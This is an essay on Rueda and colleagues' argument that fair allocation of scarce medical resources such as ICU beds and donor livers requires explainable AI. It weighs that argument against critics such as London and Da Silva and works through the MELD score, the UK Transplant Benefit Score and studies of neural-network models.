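# Jon Rueda and colleagues on explainability and procedural fairness in medical AI allocation

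## The dispute over accurate but unexplained medical AI

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to read scans, estimate how likely a patient is to die and suggest treatments. Many of the most accurate systems are deep neural networks, programs that adjust many internal weights until their outputs match a large set of past cases. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, and often nobody can say why the program scored one patient higher than another. Philosophers and bioethicists disagree about how much this matters. Some think a hospital may rely on such a system once tests show it is accurate. Others think people whose health depends on a decision should be able to learn the reasons for it.

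In *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues argue that accuracy improves the results of allocating scarce medical resources, such as donor organs and intensive-care beds, but that a fair procedure also requires an algorithm people can explain. The six authors, all based in Spain, are Jon Rueda, Janet Delgado Rodríguez, Iris Parra Jounou, Joaquín Hortal-Carmona, Txetxu Ausín and David Rodríguez-Arias. They published the article on 21 December 2022 in the Open Forum section of the journal *AI & Society*, with a BBVA Foundation grant for research on bias in COVID-19 location algorithms and triage algorithms, which sort patients by urgency. Pandemic PACT, a database of research grants, lists the award at about $84,000. The grant applicants worried about gaps in the data, such as thinner records on women, and about algorithms trained on unfair past decisions, such as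 a medical team's refusal to admit elderly patients.

### Accuracy, explainability and opacity

By accuracy Rueda and colleagues mean how precisely a system performs a diagnostic or prognostic task, and they give two measures of it. Precision is the share of the system's positive predictions that turn out to be true. Recall is the share of real cases that the system caught. Write TP for true positives, FP for false positives (alarms that proved wrong) and FN for false negatives (cases the system missed):

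precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, of whom 80 die and 20 survive. Another 40 patients die whom the model had marked as safe. Precision is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%, and recall is 80 / (80 + 40), or about 67%. A model that predicted death for everyone would have perfect recall because it would miss no deaths, but its precision would fall to the hospital's ordinary death rate. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. An AUC of 1 means that the model ranks every patient who dies as higher risk than every patient who survives, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

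These figures all describe a model's record over many patients, and a particular patient cannot learn from them why she got her score.

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how and why a model produced a given output. An opaque algorithm, or black box, has low explainability because people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they built it. The designers of a neural network know how many layers it has and how training adjusts the weights, but they cannot trace how one patient's blood tests led to that patient's score. A company that keeps a simple formula secret creates a different problem, which it could fix by publishing the formula. Rueda and colleagues accept that gaining accuracy often means losing explainability, but they deny that it must.

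They also distinguish two kinds of explanation. A model-centric explanation describes the system the same way to everyone, while a subject-centric explanation is tailored to the person the decision affects. An engineer might want a description of the network to improve it, but a patient who has just lost an intensive-care bed wants to know, in words she can use, what counted against her.

Rueda and colleagues think that medicine owes patients subject-centric explanations for ethical reasons. Explanations also have scientific value for researchers, but a patient's claim to one does not rest on her curiosity. Clinical decisions affect her health, so they must be justified and not arbitrary. An explanation does not by itself justify a decision, but it can reveal grounds for contesting it. If a hospital told a patient that the model had lowered her score because of her home address, she would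 learn that she had excellent grounds for contesting the refusal.

### London's case for accuracy

The article's main opponent is the ethicist Alex John London, who set out his position in a 2019 essay. London begins with Aristotle's account of expertise, which contrasts people who know from experience that eating chicken is healthy with the physician, who also knows that it is healthy because chicken is a lean meat and lean meat promotes health. Structural engineers resemble this physician rather well, since they know the loads and the materials and can therefore say why a bridge will stand. London objects that critics of black boxes expect doctors to be like engineers, when far too little is known about the causes of disease for that.

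London's examples are two drugs that doctors knew from experience to be beneficial. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before understanding its mechanism. They had used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century when London wrote, and why it works was still uncertain.

Worse, the explanations medicine does have are often false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Another trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and its organizers stopped it early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. Doctors could have readily explained why either treatment should work. London concludes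 that where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation.

London extends this argument to AI. If a hospital picks the less accurate of two models because its staff can follow the reasoning, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo needless tests. Unless some further benefit offsets those harms, London writes, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice." He also doubts that interpretability would help much. If it means giving a plausible explanation after the fact, both people and machines can do that, and the explanation may have little to do with how the decision was made. If it means stepping through every calculation, most human decisions fail the test as well. People who can read a model may also be tempted to mistake its correlations for causes.

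London wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which researchers have validated it, first on data from varied settings and then in prospective trials against standard care. Repeated checks would follow deployment. He thinks these limits would also secure accountability and protect patients from arbitrary power.

The drug analogy is weaker than it looks. A psychiatrist who cannot say how lithium acts on the brain can still say that she prescribed it to this patient because he has bipolar disorder and lithium has helped others with the condition. An opaque model does not provide that kind of reason for an individual decision. London replies that doctors constantly adjust treatment for age, sex or other illnesses based on hunches they could not fully explain. That is true, but a colleague or patient can at least ask the doctor about those hunches and challenge the answer,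 even if it is incomplete.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

Much of this disagreement centers on one well-known case. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method whose weights people can read.

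A less accurate model in the same project, built from readable rules, included a strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But if hospitals had used the rule to decide admissions, they would have sent home patients who needed that care to survive.

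Nobody saw the rule inside the neural network, but the researchers inferred that the network had learned it too, since it had trained on similar records. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps one concerning pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

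London, by contrast, thinks the network was not biased, provided it is used to answer the right question. Its low score for asthma patients is correct as a forecast of who dies under standard care. The score becomes an error only when someone treats it as a measure of how much care a patient needs. His remedy is to work out what judgments a dataset can support, validate the model for those judgments and forbid other uses.

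He is right about the source of the mistake. But the project's stated use was deciding whom to admit, and the usual accuracy check would not have revealed that the model was unfit for it. Researchers check a model against records held back from training. Those records came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients also went to intensive care and survived, so the dangerous prediction would have counted as correct. A prospective trial of the sort London recommends might have exposed the problem, at some risk to the asthma patients in it. A person found the problem first by reading a rule, which was easier and safer than running a trial. The case shows that "tested accuracy" can mean accuracy at a slightly different task from the one the hospital has in mind, though it does not show that every medical model must be explainable.

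Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) make a separate reply to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They argue that doctors and patients may make better use of a model they understand, so a less accurate but interpretable model sometimes does patients more good.

### Robbins on which decisions need explaining

Rueda and colleagues name a second sceptic, the philosopher Scott Robbins. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Robbins criticises the general principle that AI must be explicable, which Microsoft, Google and many others have adopted in some form. He argues that the requirement should apply to particular decisions made with AI rather than to AI itself. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation, but when she suddenly starts dancing, he accepts a shrug. It would be odd to conclude from this that children must be explicable. Only some of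 their actions, chiefly the harmful ones, call for an explanation, and Robbins thinks the same is true of decisions made with AI.

Plenty of useful systems then need no explanation. Robbins mentions software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, with 93% accuracy against 73% for human operators. He also mentions image classifiers that flag moles as malignant, where the consequence of a positive result is only a biopsy. (The mole example is a little too comfortable, because a malignant mole that the classifier passes as harmless can kill.)

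The "catch" in Robbins's title concerns the decisions that do need explaining. An explanation helps only if a human can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, Robbins argues, they can write those reasons into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. This seems too quick, because rejecting a bad reason takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones and weighting them correctly. A loan officer can recognize that skin colour is an unacceptable reason without being able to write down the best formula for predicting who will repay.

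Rueda and colleagues group Robbins with London as denying that explainability is always necessary. But on allocation decisions, his view is closer to theirs, and stricter. He holds that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, whereas they allow opaque algorithms to support allocation under certain conditions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, accordingly counts Robbins among the defenders of explanation.

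There is disagreement about who should receive an explanation. Rueda and colleagues cite Robbins for the suggestion that people affected by a clinical algorithm may request one, but he mainly argues that the purpose of an explanation is to keep a human in control of the decision. On his view the physician needs it, because she can judge whether a highlighted region of a brain scan supports a tumour diagnosis and the patient usually cannot. He grants only that the affected person should sometimes get an explanation as well, for other purposes such as contesting a mistake.

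### From treating one patient to choosing between patients

Rueda and colleagues agree with London that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, and that this rarely troubles anyone. In a footnote they suggest that accuracy in his essay may be standing in for beneficence, the duty to do good to patients. That reading helps identify the gap they want to fill. When a doctor prescribes lithium without knowing its mechanism, the patient who bears the risk is also the one who stands to benefit. When a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, one patient gains and the other loses. A more accurate model may well save more lives over a year of such choices, and London's argument gives the hospital a strong reason to use it, but it offers much less to the patient who did not get the bed.

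The pneumonia project is a partial exception among London's examples, because it was meant to decide who should have a place in hospital. He treats it as a problem of matching a model to its task, and does not ask what an asthma patient could demand to know if the hospital sent her home.

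## The argument from procedural fairness

The patient who did not get the bed may complain that it would have done more good if she had had it, or that the hospital chose unfairly, whatever good came of the choice. A more accurate model helps the hospital show that the bed went where it did the most good. Rueda and colleagues think that showing the choice was fair takes an explainable model. They do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

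1. When a hospital allocates a scarce resource, good results matter, and accurate predictions help to produce them.
2. Good results are not enough for justice. The process behind them must also be fair.
3. A fair process is transparent, avoids unethical bias and leaves somebody accountable.
4. If nobody can explain the model behind an allocation, the process falls short on all three counts.
5. So procedural fairness requires explainability.
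6. Justice should judge results and process together.
7. Therefore developers of allocation algorithms should pursue both accuracy and explainability.

The article is inconsistent about how strong the demand for explainability is. It calls explainability "an indispensable requirement" of procedural fairness, but also an "aspiration" for future technology. If explainability is a requirement, a procedure that lacks it is unfair, but if it is an aspiration, the procedure is only worse than it could be.

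### What accuracy contributes

Outcome-oriented justice is the view that a distribution is fair when its results are good or fairly shared. Utilitarians, its best-known defenders, want the greatest total benefit. In medicine they may measure benefit in lives saved, years of life or quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as less. Suppose an intensive-care bed would give Ana ten more years at a quality of 0.8, or 8 QALYs, and Ben six more years in full health, or 6 QALYs. If a model overestimates Ben's survival by three years, it predicts 9 QALYs for him. The hospital then gives him the bed, which produces 2 fewer QALYs than giving it to Ana would have.

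Not all outcome-oriented views add up benefits in this way. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for example, asks whether people have a fair share of central human capabilities, such as the ability to live a healthy life of normal length. Rueda and colleagues grant that accuracy generally comes first on all these views. Explanations still have some use, because staff who can see why a model went wrong may be able to improve it. But an outcome-oriented hospital can reasonably give them up if doing so brings enough benefit.

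They then raise two challenges. One is that maximizing benefit can systematically disadvantage certain groups. Old people have fewer years to gain, and poor people more often have other illnesses that reduce what a treatment can do for them, so both tend to fare badly when resources are short. This is a serious objection to maximizing QALYs, but it does not yet support explainability. A perfectly explainable model that counted QALYs would rank old patients behind young ones just as often. The objection does show that somebody has to defend the choice of what to predict, because a model's accuracy cannot justify that choice.

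The other challenge is that a hospital must check its allocations for unethical bias, which means looking at both the model's results and how it reached them. Rueda and colleagues use this claim to move from outcomes to procedures, and much of their argument depends on whether it is true.

### Four conditions for a fair process

On a procedural view, a distribution is fair only if the process that produced it meets certain standards. The legal idea of due process is one example. For health care, Rueda and colleagues turn to accountability for reasonableness, a framework that the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed in 1997 in an article about health insurers. People disagree about whom to treat when there is not enough for everyone, but Daniels and Sabin hoped that they could still agree on a fair way to decide. Dupras, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Accountability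 for Reasonableness as a Framework*, set out its four conditions:

- Relevance: decision-makers rely on evidence, values and principles that fair-minded people would accept as legitimate reasons.
- Publicity: they disclose their criteria and their grounds.
- Appeals: affected people can challenge decisions, and decision-makers can revise them.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that decision-makers keep to the other conditions.

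Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, report that the framework shaped thinking at NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Dupras and colleagues note that health systems have also used it in organ transplantation.

Rueda and colleagues describe accountability for reasonableness in a single sentence, which covers publicity and appeals. They leave out enforcement, and they raise relevance only implicitly, when they worry that an opaque model may have relied on inappropriate considerations. They say the framework can apply to explainable AI, but they do not show that each of its conditions calls for an explainable model.

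Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that opaque AI can meet all four. He is responding to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, not to Rueda and colleagues. Maclure wants the law to require organizations to be able to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He appeals to public reason, John Rawls's idea that those who hold political power owe people reasons they can accept. Da Silva replies that public reason requires good reasons and a chance to challenge decisions, and has never required insight into how a medical tool works. Ethics boards review a tool's trials, regulators check its safety and efficacy, and public health systems weigh its costs. These checks produce reasons that people can examine. If the checks are too lax, governments should tighten them for drugs and other devices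 too.

Da Silva takes this quite far. He imagines a tool that keeps performing well in varied populations, although an analysis of its inputs gives odd explanations for its recommendations. He would investigate the oddity but leave the tool in use.

He discusses rationing only briefly, saying that health systems that largely meet the four conditions already fund products whose workings nobody understands, and that few people object. But funding a drug that nobody understands is different from using a model that nobody understands to decide who gets the drug. The drug's unknown mechanism plays no part in refusing anyone. When an opaque model ranks two patients, its output is much of the reason one of them is refused, and the hospital cannot explain that output.

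Whether that breaks the four conditions depends on which decision they apply to. Daniels and Sabin wrote mainly about policies that set limits, such as an insurer's list of covered treatments. Adopting a model is also a policy decision. A hospital can announce that it wants to save as many life-years as possible, publish the evidence that the model predicts survival well, hear objections and submit to a regulator. It can do all this even if the model is a black box, so Da Silva is right about policies.

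A decision to refuse a particular patient is harder to accommodate. If she appeals, reviewers can check that staff entered her blood results correctly and followed the rules, but not whether the model gave weight to something irrelevant in her case. Buijsman points out that a person may accept all the facts and still contest the reasoning. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, discuss Da Silva's argument alongside that of Rueda and colleagues and reply that patients keep their right to understand and appeal as long as a human makes the decision. That reply works if the human has independent reasons, but if the only reason is that the model ranked the patient lower, reviewers still cannot check whether the ranking was based on something irrelevant.

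The four conditions therefore require an explainable model only if each refusal, and not just the general policy, must rest on reasons the patient can examine. Rueda and colleagues evidently believe that each refusal must, since they hold that patients are owed explanations. But this is an extra premise, and the framework is too loosely specified to establish it. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid (2009) finds Daniels unclear even about in what sense the framework makes decisions fair, and concludes that its conditions need to be specified further and amended.

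### Transparency

Besides appealing to the framework, Rueda and colleagues link explainability to three aims of a fair process, beginning with transparency. A transparent system lets people observe the data, the variables and the relations between them that led to a result. Rueda and colleagues treat transparency as a precondition of explanation, because people cannot explain workings they cannot observe. They also expect it to help people find bias, check safety and decide whether to trust the system. But they do not think it is always good in itself, because disclosure can endanger patients' privacy.

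A refused patient would learn nothing from a printout of a neural network's weights, however, so observing the workings is not enough. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that interpretability is often just a means to another end, such as justification, and that people have mistaken one possible solution for the problem itself. She also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. In a summary of her article, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why she gave an answer, describes how her neurons are firing.

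This is awkward for Rueda and colleagues, who define explainability largely in causal terms but want it for justification. Their argument can still work if they require only that a patient know which facts about her counted, in which direction and roughly how much, rather than the full causal explanation. If she is told that her kidney function lowered her chances, she can dispute whether it did and whether it should have.

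### Bias that returns through proxies

Rueda and colleagues list unrepresentative samples, poor training data, skewed labels from human annotators, and proxies as sources of bias. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another, so a model's results can still depend on race or gender after developers remove those variables from its inputs.

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a set of recommendations from an international panel of experts, describes a well-known case in which hospitals in the United States used software from Optum to direct extra care to the patients with the greatest predicted needs. The software helped manage the care of more than 200 million people. It did not use race as an input, but it used health-care costs as a proxy for need, and so gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally sick. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer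 or Measuring Tape?*, recounts that when researchers used health status instead of past costs, many more people of color qualified for the extra care.

Rueda and colleagues argue that an opaque procedure prevents anyone from verifying that a decision is free of inappropriate considerations and unethical bias. The Optum case counts against their claim about bias. Researchers found bias in the Optum scores by comparing them with patients' actual health, and Da Silva cites their study as proof that people can detect bias in AI that is not explainable. Krishnan argues more generally, according to Buijsman, that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can then correct it without making the model explainable. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) goes further and claims that discrimination should be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person,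 because investigators can examine the algorithm's data and test its outputs. But that works only if the law makes developers store the training data and open it to examination.

Rueda and colleagues anticipate something like this objection. They write that assessing a model's performance across demographic groups does not solve the problem of bias, because bias also comes from inequities in society. That is true, but explaining the model does not remove those inequities either, as Blackman and Veerapen observe.

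Rueda and colleagues have a better answer in their phrase "inappropriate considerations". Suppose a model predicts shorter survival for patients from a poor district. The prediction may be based on kidney disease, which is more common there, or on the address itself, and either could produce the same gap between districts. An auditor can often separate the two by comparing patients with the same illnesses, but only for the groups and illnesses that somebody recorded and thought to test. The researchers in the pneumonia project feared the patterns they had not thought of. A patient also learns little about her own refusal from an audit of groups.

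Another of Heinrichs's examples, NarxCare, shows how knowing the criteria can help an individual. This American system predicts who will misuse prescription drugs, and doctors began consulting it before prescribing pain medication. Seeing several prescribers, traveling far or paying in cash raised a patient's risk score. A rural patient who knows that distance raised her score can explain that the nearest specialist is far away, and she doesn't need statistics on thousands of other patients to do so.

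Heinrichs draws a different lesson, which is a problem for Daniels and Sabin as well as for Rueda and colleagues. The relevance condition concerns the reasons decision-makers appeal to, but they can appeal only to acceptable reasons and still use a procedure that treats groups very differently. American kidney allocation once aimed to get the most QALYs from each organ, so it gave weight to tissue matching, because a well-matched kidney lasts longer. Most donors were white and tissue types differ between populations, so people of color received fewer transplants. A reformed policy gave matching less weight, which narrowed the gap but somewhat reduced the total benefit.

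Anyone could have explained that policy to a patient, and each reason in it sounded fair. People learned of its unequal effect by counting who got kidneys. Heinrichs therefore wants the relevance condition to also require decision-makers to measure how their criteria affect different groups, with AI if necessary, before deciding whether the criteria are acceptable. Daniels and Sabin say that allocation decisions must not be discriminatory, but without measurements decision-makers may not know that they are breaking that rule.

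Rueda and colleagues can accept this amendment, since their own challenge about the old and the poor concerns unequal effects on groups. But they would then have to concede that explainability is at most one tool for avoiding bias, because avoiding bias requires measuring outcomes whether or not the model is explainable.

### Accountability after a refusal

Rueda and colleagues think opacity would be especially troubling if a patient died after an algorithm helped a hospital refuse her a life-saving resource. To assign responsibility, people need to retrace the steps that led to the refusal, and they can't retrace the steps inside a black box. They admit that patients could also complain about an explainable model if its poor accuracy sent the resource to the wrong person, but they argue that this mistake would at least be traceable.

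This confuses the question of who is responsible for a death with the question of why it happened. The law can often settle who is responsible without examining how the model works. Da Silva, for instance, proposes that providers should be liable if they use a tool on a population for which it hasn't been validated, whether or not anyone understands why the tool failed. Finding out why a patient died is harder. A patient who is refused a bed may die even though the model worked perfectly, because there was only one bed. Her family will want to know whether the model made a mistake. A good overall record makes a mistake less likely, but it doesn't show whether one occurred in her case.

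Rueda and colleagues also worry about the firms that build these models. If a firm isn't held accountable for a program that nobody can understand, it has an incentive to make its next program more complex and even harder to scrutinize. This worry is reasonable, but it supports strict liability at least as well as it supports explainability. A firm that had to pay for its model's errors even when nobody could explain them would gain no protection from making the model obscure. It might even prefer a model it could inspect, because that model might cost less to insure.

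### Results and process together

Rueda and colleagues associate accuracy with outcomes and explainability with procedures, but they decline to choose between the two. They draw on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is the result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes the process that led to it. For example, two hospitals might each give their last bed to the patient with the best prospects, one by following published criteria and the other because a doctor did a favor for a friend, who happened to be that patient. The culmination outcomes are the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ. The patient who was refused the bed at the second hospital was wronged, even though a fair process would also have refused her.

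Rueda and colleagues conclude that developers of allocation algorithms should aim for comprehensive outcomes, and so try to maximize both the accuracy of the predictions and the explainability of the process.

There is good reason not to judge an allocation by its procedure alone. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, compare setting health-care priorities with tossing a coin. The result of a fair toss is fair because heads is morally no better than tails, but some allocations of health care are better than others, however carefully a committee reached them. An explainable model that predicts badly can lead to wasted organs even when every decision is carefully documented.

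However, Sen's distinction does not show that explainability is the part of the process that matters. The hospital that did a favor was wrong to be partial, and an opaque model applied equally to everyone would have prevented that. To get from "process matters" to "the model must be explainable", Rueda and colleagues still need the premise that each patient is owed the reasons why she was refused.

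The distinction also doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for a fair process. If one model is both the most accurate and the easiest to explain, developers should choose it. Rueda and colleagues cite systems that reach satisfactory levels of both, but their examples come from medical imaging, where nobody is competing for a scarce resource. Some evidence from allocation is encouraging. *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation*, which includes an application to kidney transplantation, finds very limited benefits, if any, from less explainable models beyond a certain threshold, though it cautions that the pattern may vary between allocation problems. Where the trade-off is real, a hospital must choose between an opaque model that would save more patients and an explainable one that would save fewer, and the ideal of a comprehensive outcome does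 not settle how many lives it should give up for an explanation.

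## Liver allocation as the test case

Rueda and colleagues test their argument on donor livers, which are so scarce that a patient passed over may die. They follow liver allocation through three stages: a score based on three blood tests, a British formula with 28 variables, and neural networks that match donors to recipients. They argue that predictions improve with each stage but become harder to explain.

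### MELD, a score from three blood tests

For about two decades most countries have offered livers first to the patients most likely to die while waiting. They usually measure that risk with the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD). It uses bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails to clear it, creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, and the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The United States adopted this version in 2002, with bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per deciliter and "ln" for the natural logarithm:

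MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 has a score of 5.24 + 6.58 + 3.88 + 6.43, or about 22. If her creatinine rises to 2.5, her score rises to 27, and her doctor can tell her that her kidneys account for the whole increase.

A formula as clear as MELD can still be poorly suited to allocating livers. *Liver allocation in Eurotransplant* recounts that Malinchoc and colleagues built MELD in 2000 to predict survival after a procedure that diverts blood around the liver, not survival on a waiting list. MELD has also disadvantaged women. It uses creatinine, which depends partly on muscle mass, so a woman often scores lower than a man whose kidneys work equally badly. The United States now uses a revised version, MELD 3.0, which was meant to reduce this disadvantage. HCPLive (2026) reports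 on a study of more than 60,000 transplant candidates in which women at first received more top offers and more transplants, but the improvement did not last. Although the creatinine term was visible to everyone, finding out how much harm it did required comparing men's and women's outcomes.

### The Transplant Benefit Score

MELD does not account for the donor or for how long the patient will live after the transplant. Rueda and colleagues explain that this matters more now that surgeons accept livers in worse condition. A patient who could have lived for decades may receive a poor liver that fails and need another transplant, while a good liver may go to someone who soon dies with the organ still working.

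The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals an allocation scheme might have. The scheme can prioritize need by treating the sickest patients, utility by choosing those who will live longest after a transplant, or benefit by choosing those who will gain the most extra life from one.

The United Kingdom chose benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation there, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. For most adults on the list, the scheme ranks patients by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS):

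TBS = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years. They come from separate regression models, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. Each starts from a baseline curve S₀(t), the chance that a reference patient is still alive at time t, and adjusts it for the patient's characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on, using fitted weights b₁, b₂ and so on:

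S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The area under the adjusted curve up to five years gives the expected days alive. A computer repeats the calculation for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available, because the donor's characteristics also affect the result.

Rueda and colleagues say that the TBS sends each liver to the recipient in whom it will last longest. That describes only utility, which is half the formula. They are right that the TBS was not built with AI. They add that all its variables are linearly related to the result, so people can still assess each variable's weight. This is true of the sum inside each regression, but the score is the difference between the areas under two curves, and the same variable can affect both, so one more year of age doesn't add a fixed number of days to the score.

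A list of the variables explains even less. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, lists 16 recipient and 6 donor characteristics, fewer than the 28 that Rueda and colleagues count. One of the 16 is whether the patient is in hospital. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, in May 2023 officials set that variable's weight to zero in the models for patients without cancer. A patient without cancer who read the list would reasonably assume that being in hospital affected her score.

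### Do neural networks predict better?

Neural networks can detect relationships that a weighted sum misses, such as a donor characteristic that is dangerous only for certain recipients. Rueda and colleagues write that these networks match livers to patients more accurately, but that nobody can report how much each variable contributed. Combinations of clinical variables could then act as proxies for a patient's address, job, gender or ethnicity, and nobody could measure how much these proxies influenced who got the liver.

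Rueda and colleagues then say that more accurate predictions of graft survival (how long the transplanted liver lasts) "can only be obtained at the expense of losing explainability." This claim is stronger than their earlier position, that accuracy and explainability often conflict but need not, and stronger than their evidence supports.

One of their main sources is a 2014 study by Briceño and colleagues, who trained neural networks on 1,003 transplants at 11 Spanish hospitals. The networks used 64 donor and recipient variables to predict whether a graft would survive for three months. The model for graft survival had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the best existing score. MELD had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, but it was not designed to predict graft survival.

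The sample was small and relatively few grafts fail, which can make a network look better than it is. *Transforming liver transplant allocation with artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a systematic review of 20 papers, includes an earlier network trained on 1,001 transplants, also from 11 Spanish hospitals. That network classified 84.46% of cases correctly, but only 16.1% of the grafts had failed within a year, so predicting success every time would have been correct in 83.9% of cases.

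Ershoff and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2020, with 57,544 American transplants and 202 variables. Their deep network predicted death within 90 days of the operation with an AUC of 0.703. An existing score that adds up points for risk factors reached 0.688, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rueda and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the networks are promising, but it is better evidence that an opaque model may add very little.

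The 2025 kidney study, *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation*, points to the same conclusion. It compares three models on American kidney transplants from 2011 to 2013, with follow-up to 2018: a Cox regression, which is the same general type of model as the TBS; a single decision tree; and a random survival forest, which combines many trees and is much harder to explain. When predicting which of two patients' grafts would last longer, the regression and the forest were both right 61% of the time, and the tree 60%.

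The study then simulates a policy of giving each kidney to the compatible patient with the longest predicted graft survival. With the regression, 65% of patients got a transplant after an average wait of 237 days, compared with 63% after 587 days with the forest. The forest predicted longer graft survival, 2,977 days against 2,677, but these predictions depend on the models' accuracy. The simulations also exposed a bias that the accuracy tests had missed. Under the forest, White patients had a 70% chance of a transplant and Hispanic patients 56%. The regression was also biased, overestimating graft survival in Black patients and underestimating it in Asian patients.

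The study covered only one organ, relied on simulations, and did not test neural networks. Its explanation for the small gains probably applies to livers too: if the recorded variables only partly determine how long a graft lasts, a more complex model cannot make up for the missing information.

A linear score understates the risk of death in the sickest patients because that risk climbs steeply at extreme blood values. A neural network can model it better. *Explainable artificial neural networks improve the performance of the Gender-Equity Model* (2024) presents GEMA-AI, a small network that predicts who will die or become too sick for a transplant within 90 days. It was trained on British patients and also tested on Australian ones. It uses the same inputs as an existing linear score, mainly bilirubin, INR, sodium and a measure of kidney function, so any gain comes from how it combines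 them. *Improving liver organ transplantation allocation with artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary on the medical blog Guts and Growth, reports that GEMA-AI predicted more accurately than the models now in use and could reduce the disadvantage to women.

GEMA-AI has so few inputs that a doctor could vary one at a time and show a patient how her risk changes. It thus comes close to combining accuracy with explainability, at least for predicting need. But it does not match donors to recipients, the harder problem that Rueda and colleagues had in mind. Developers have also tried to make matching networks interpretable. *A Novel Deep Learning Model as a Donor-Recipient Matching Tool* describes one such network, built on data from transplants in Munich.

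This evidence weakens the dilemma that Rueda and colleagues describe but supports their conclusion. If an opaque model saves few or no extra lives, a hospital gives up little by insisting on one it can explain.

### Why older patients got higher scores

The TBS has determined who is offered thousands of livers, so its record shows what goes wrong in practice. The best-known complaint is that it favors older patients, which seems odd at first because a young person usually has more years to gain from a transplant.

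Attia and colleagues examined the problem in a 2024 modelling study. They took 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit who had complete data and were ill enough to join the waiting list, and computed how the TBS would rank them. The older and younger groups were equally sick by standard measures, with a median MELD of 16 in both. Their median TBS predictions, in days, were very different:

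| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Expected survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The scores differ slightly from the subtraction of the rows above because each figure is a separate median.)

The five-year cap explains the middle row. Suppose a transplant would give a 30-year-old another 40 years and a 65-year-old another 15. The score counts at most 1,826 days for either patient, so most of the younger patient's advantage disappears. Under the cap, expected survival after a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient is predicted to die without one. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out the irony that a scheme designed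 to measure benefit ended up measuring mostly need. They report that its developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

The top row shows a separate problem. The model predicted that the younger patients would survive more than three times as long without a transplant, although they were no less sick. If that is correct, the younger patients can wait more safely, and treating older patients first prevents deaths. Death rates evened out across age groups after the scheme began. But Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. They found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to become extremely ill before an offer was likely.

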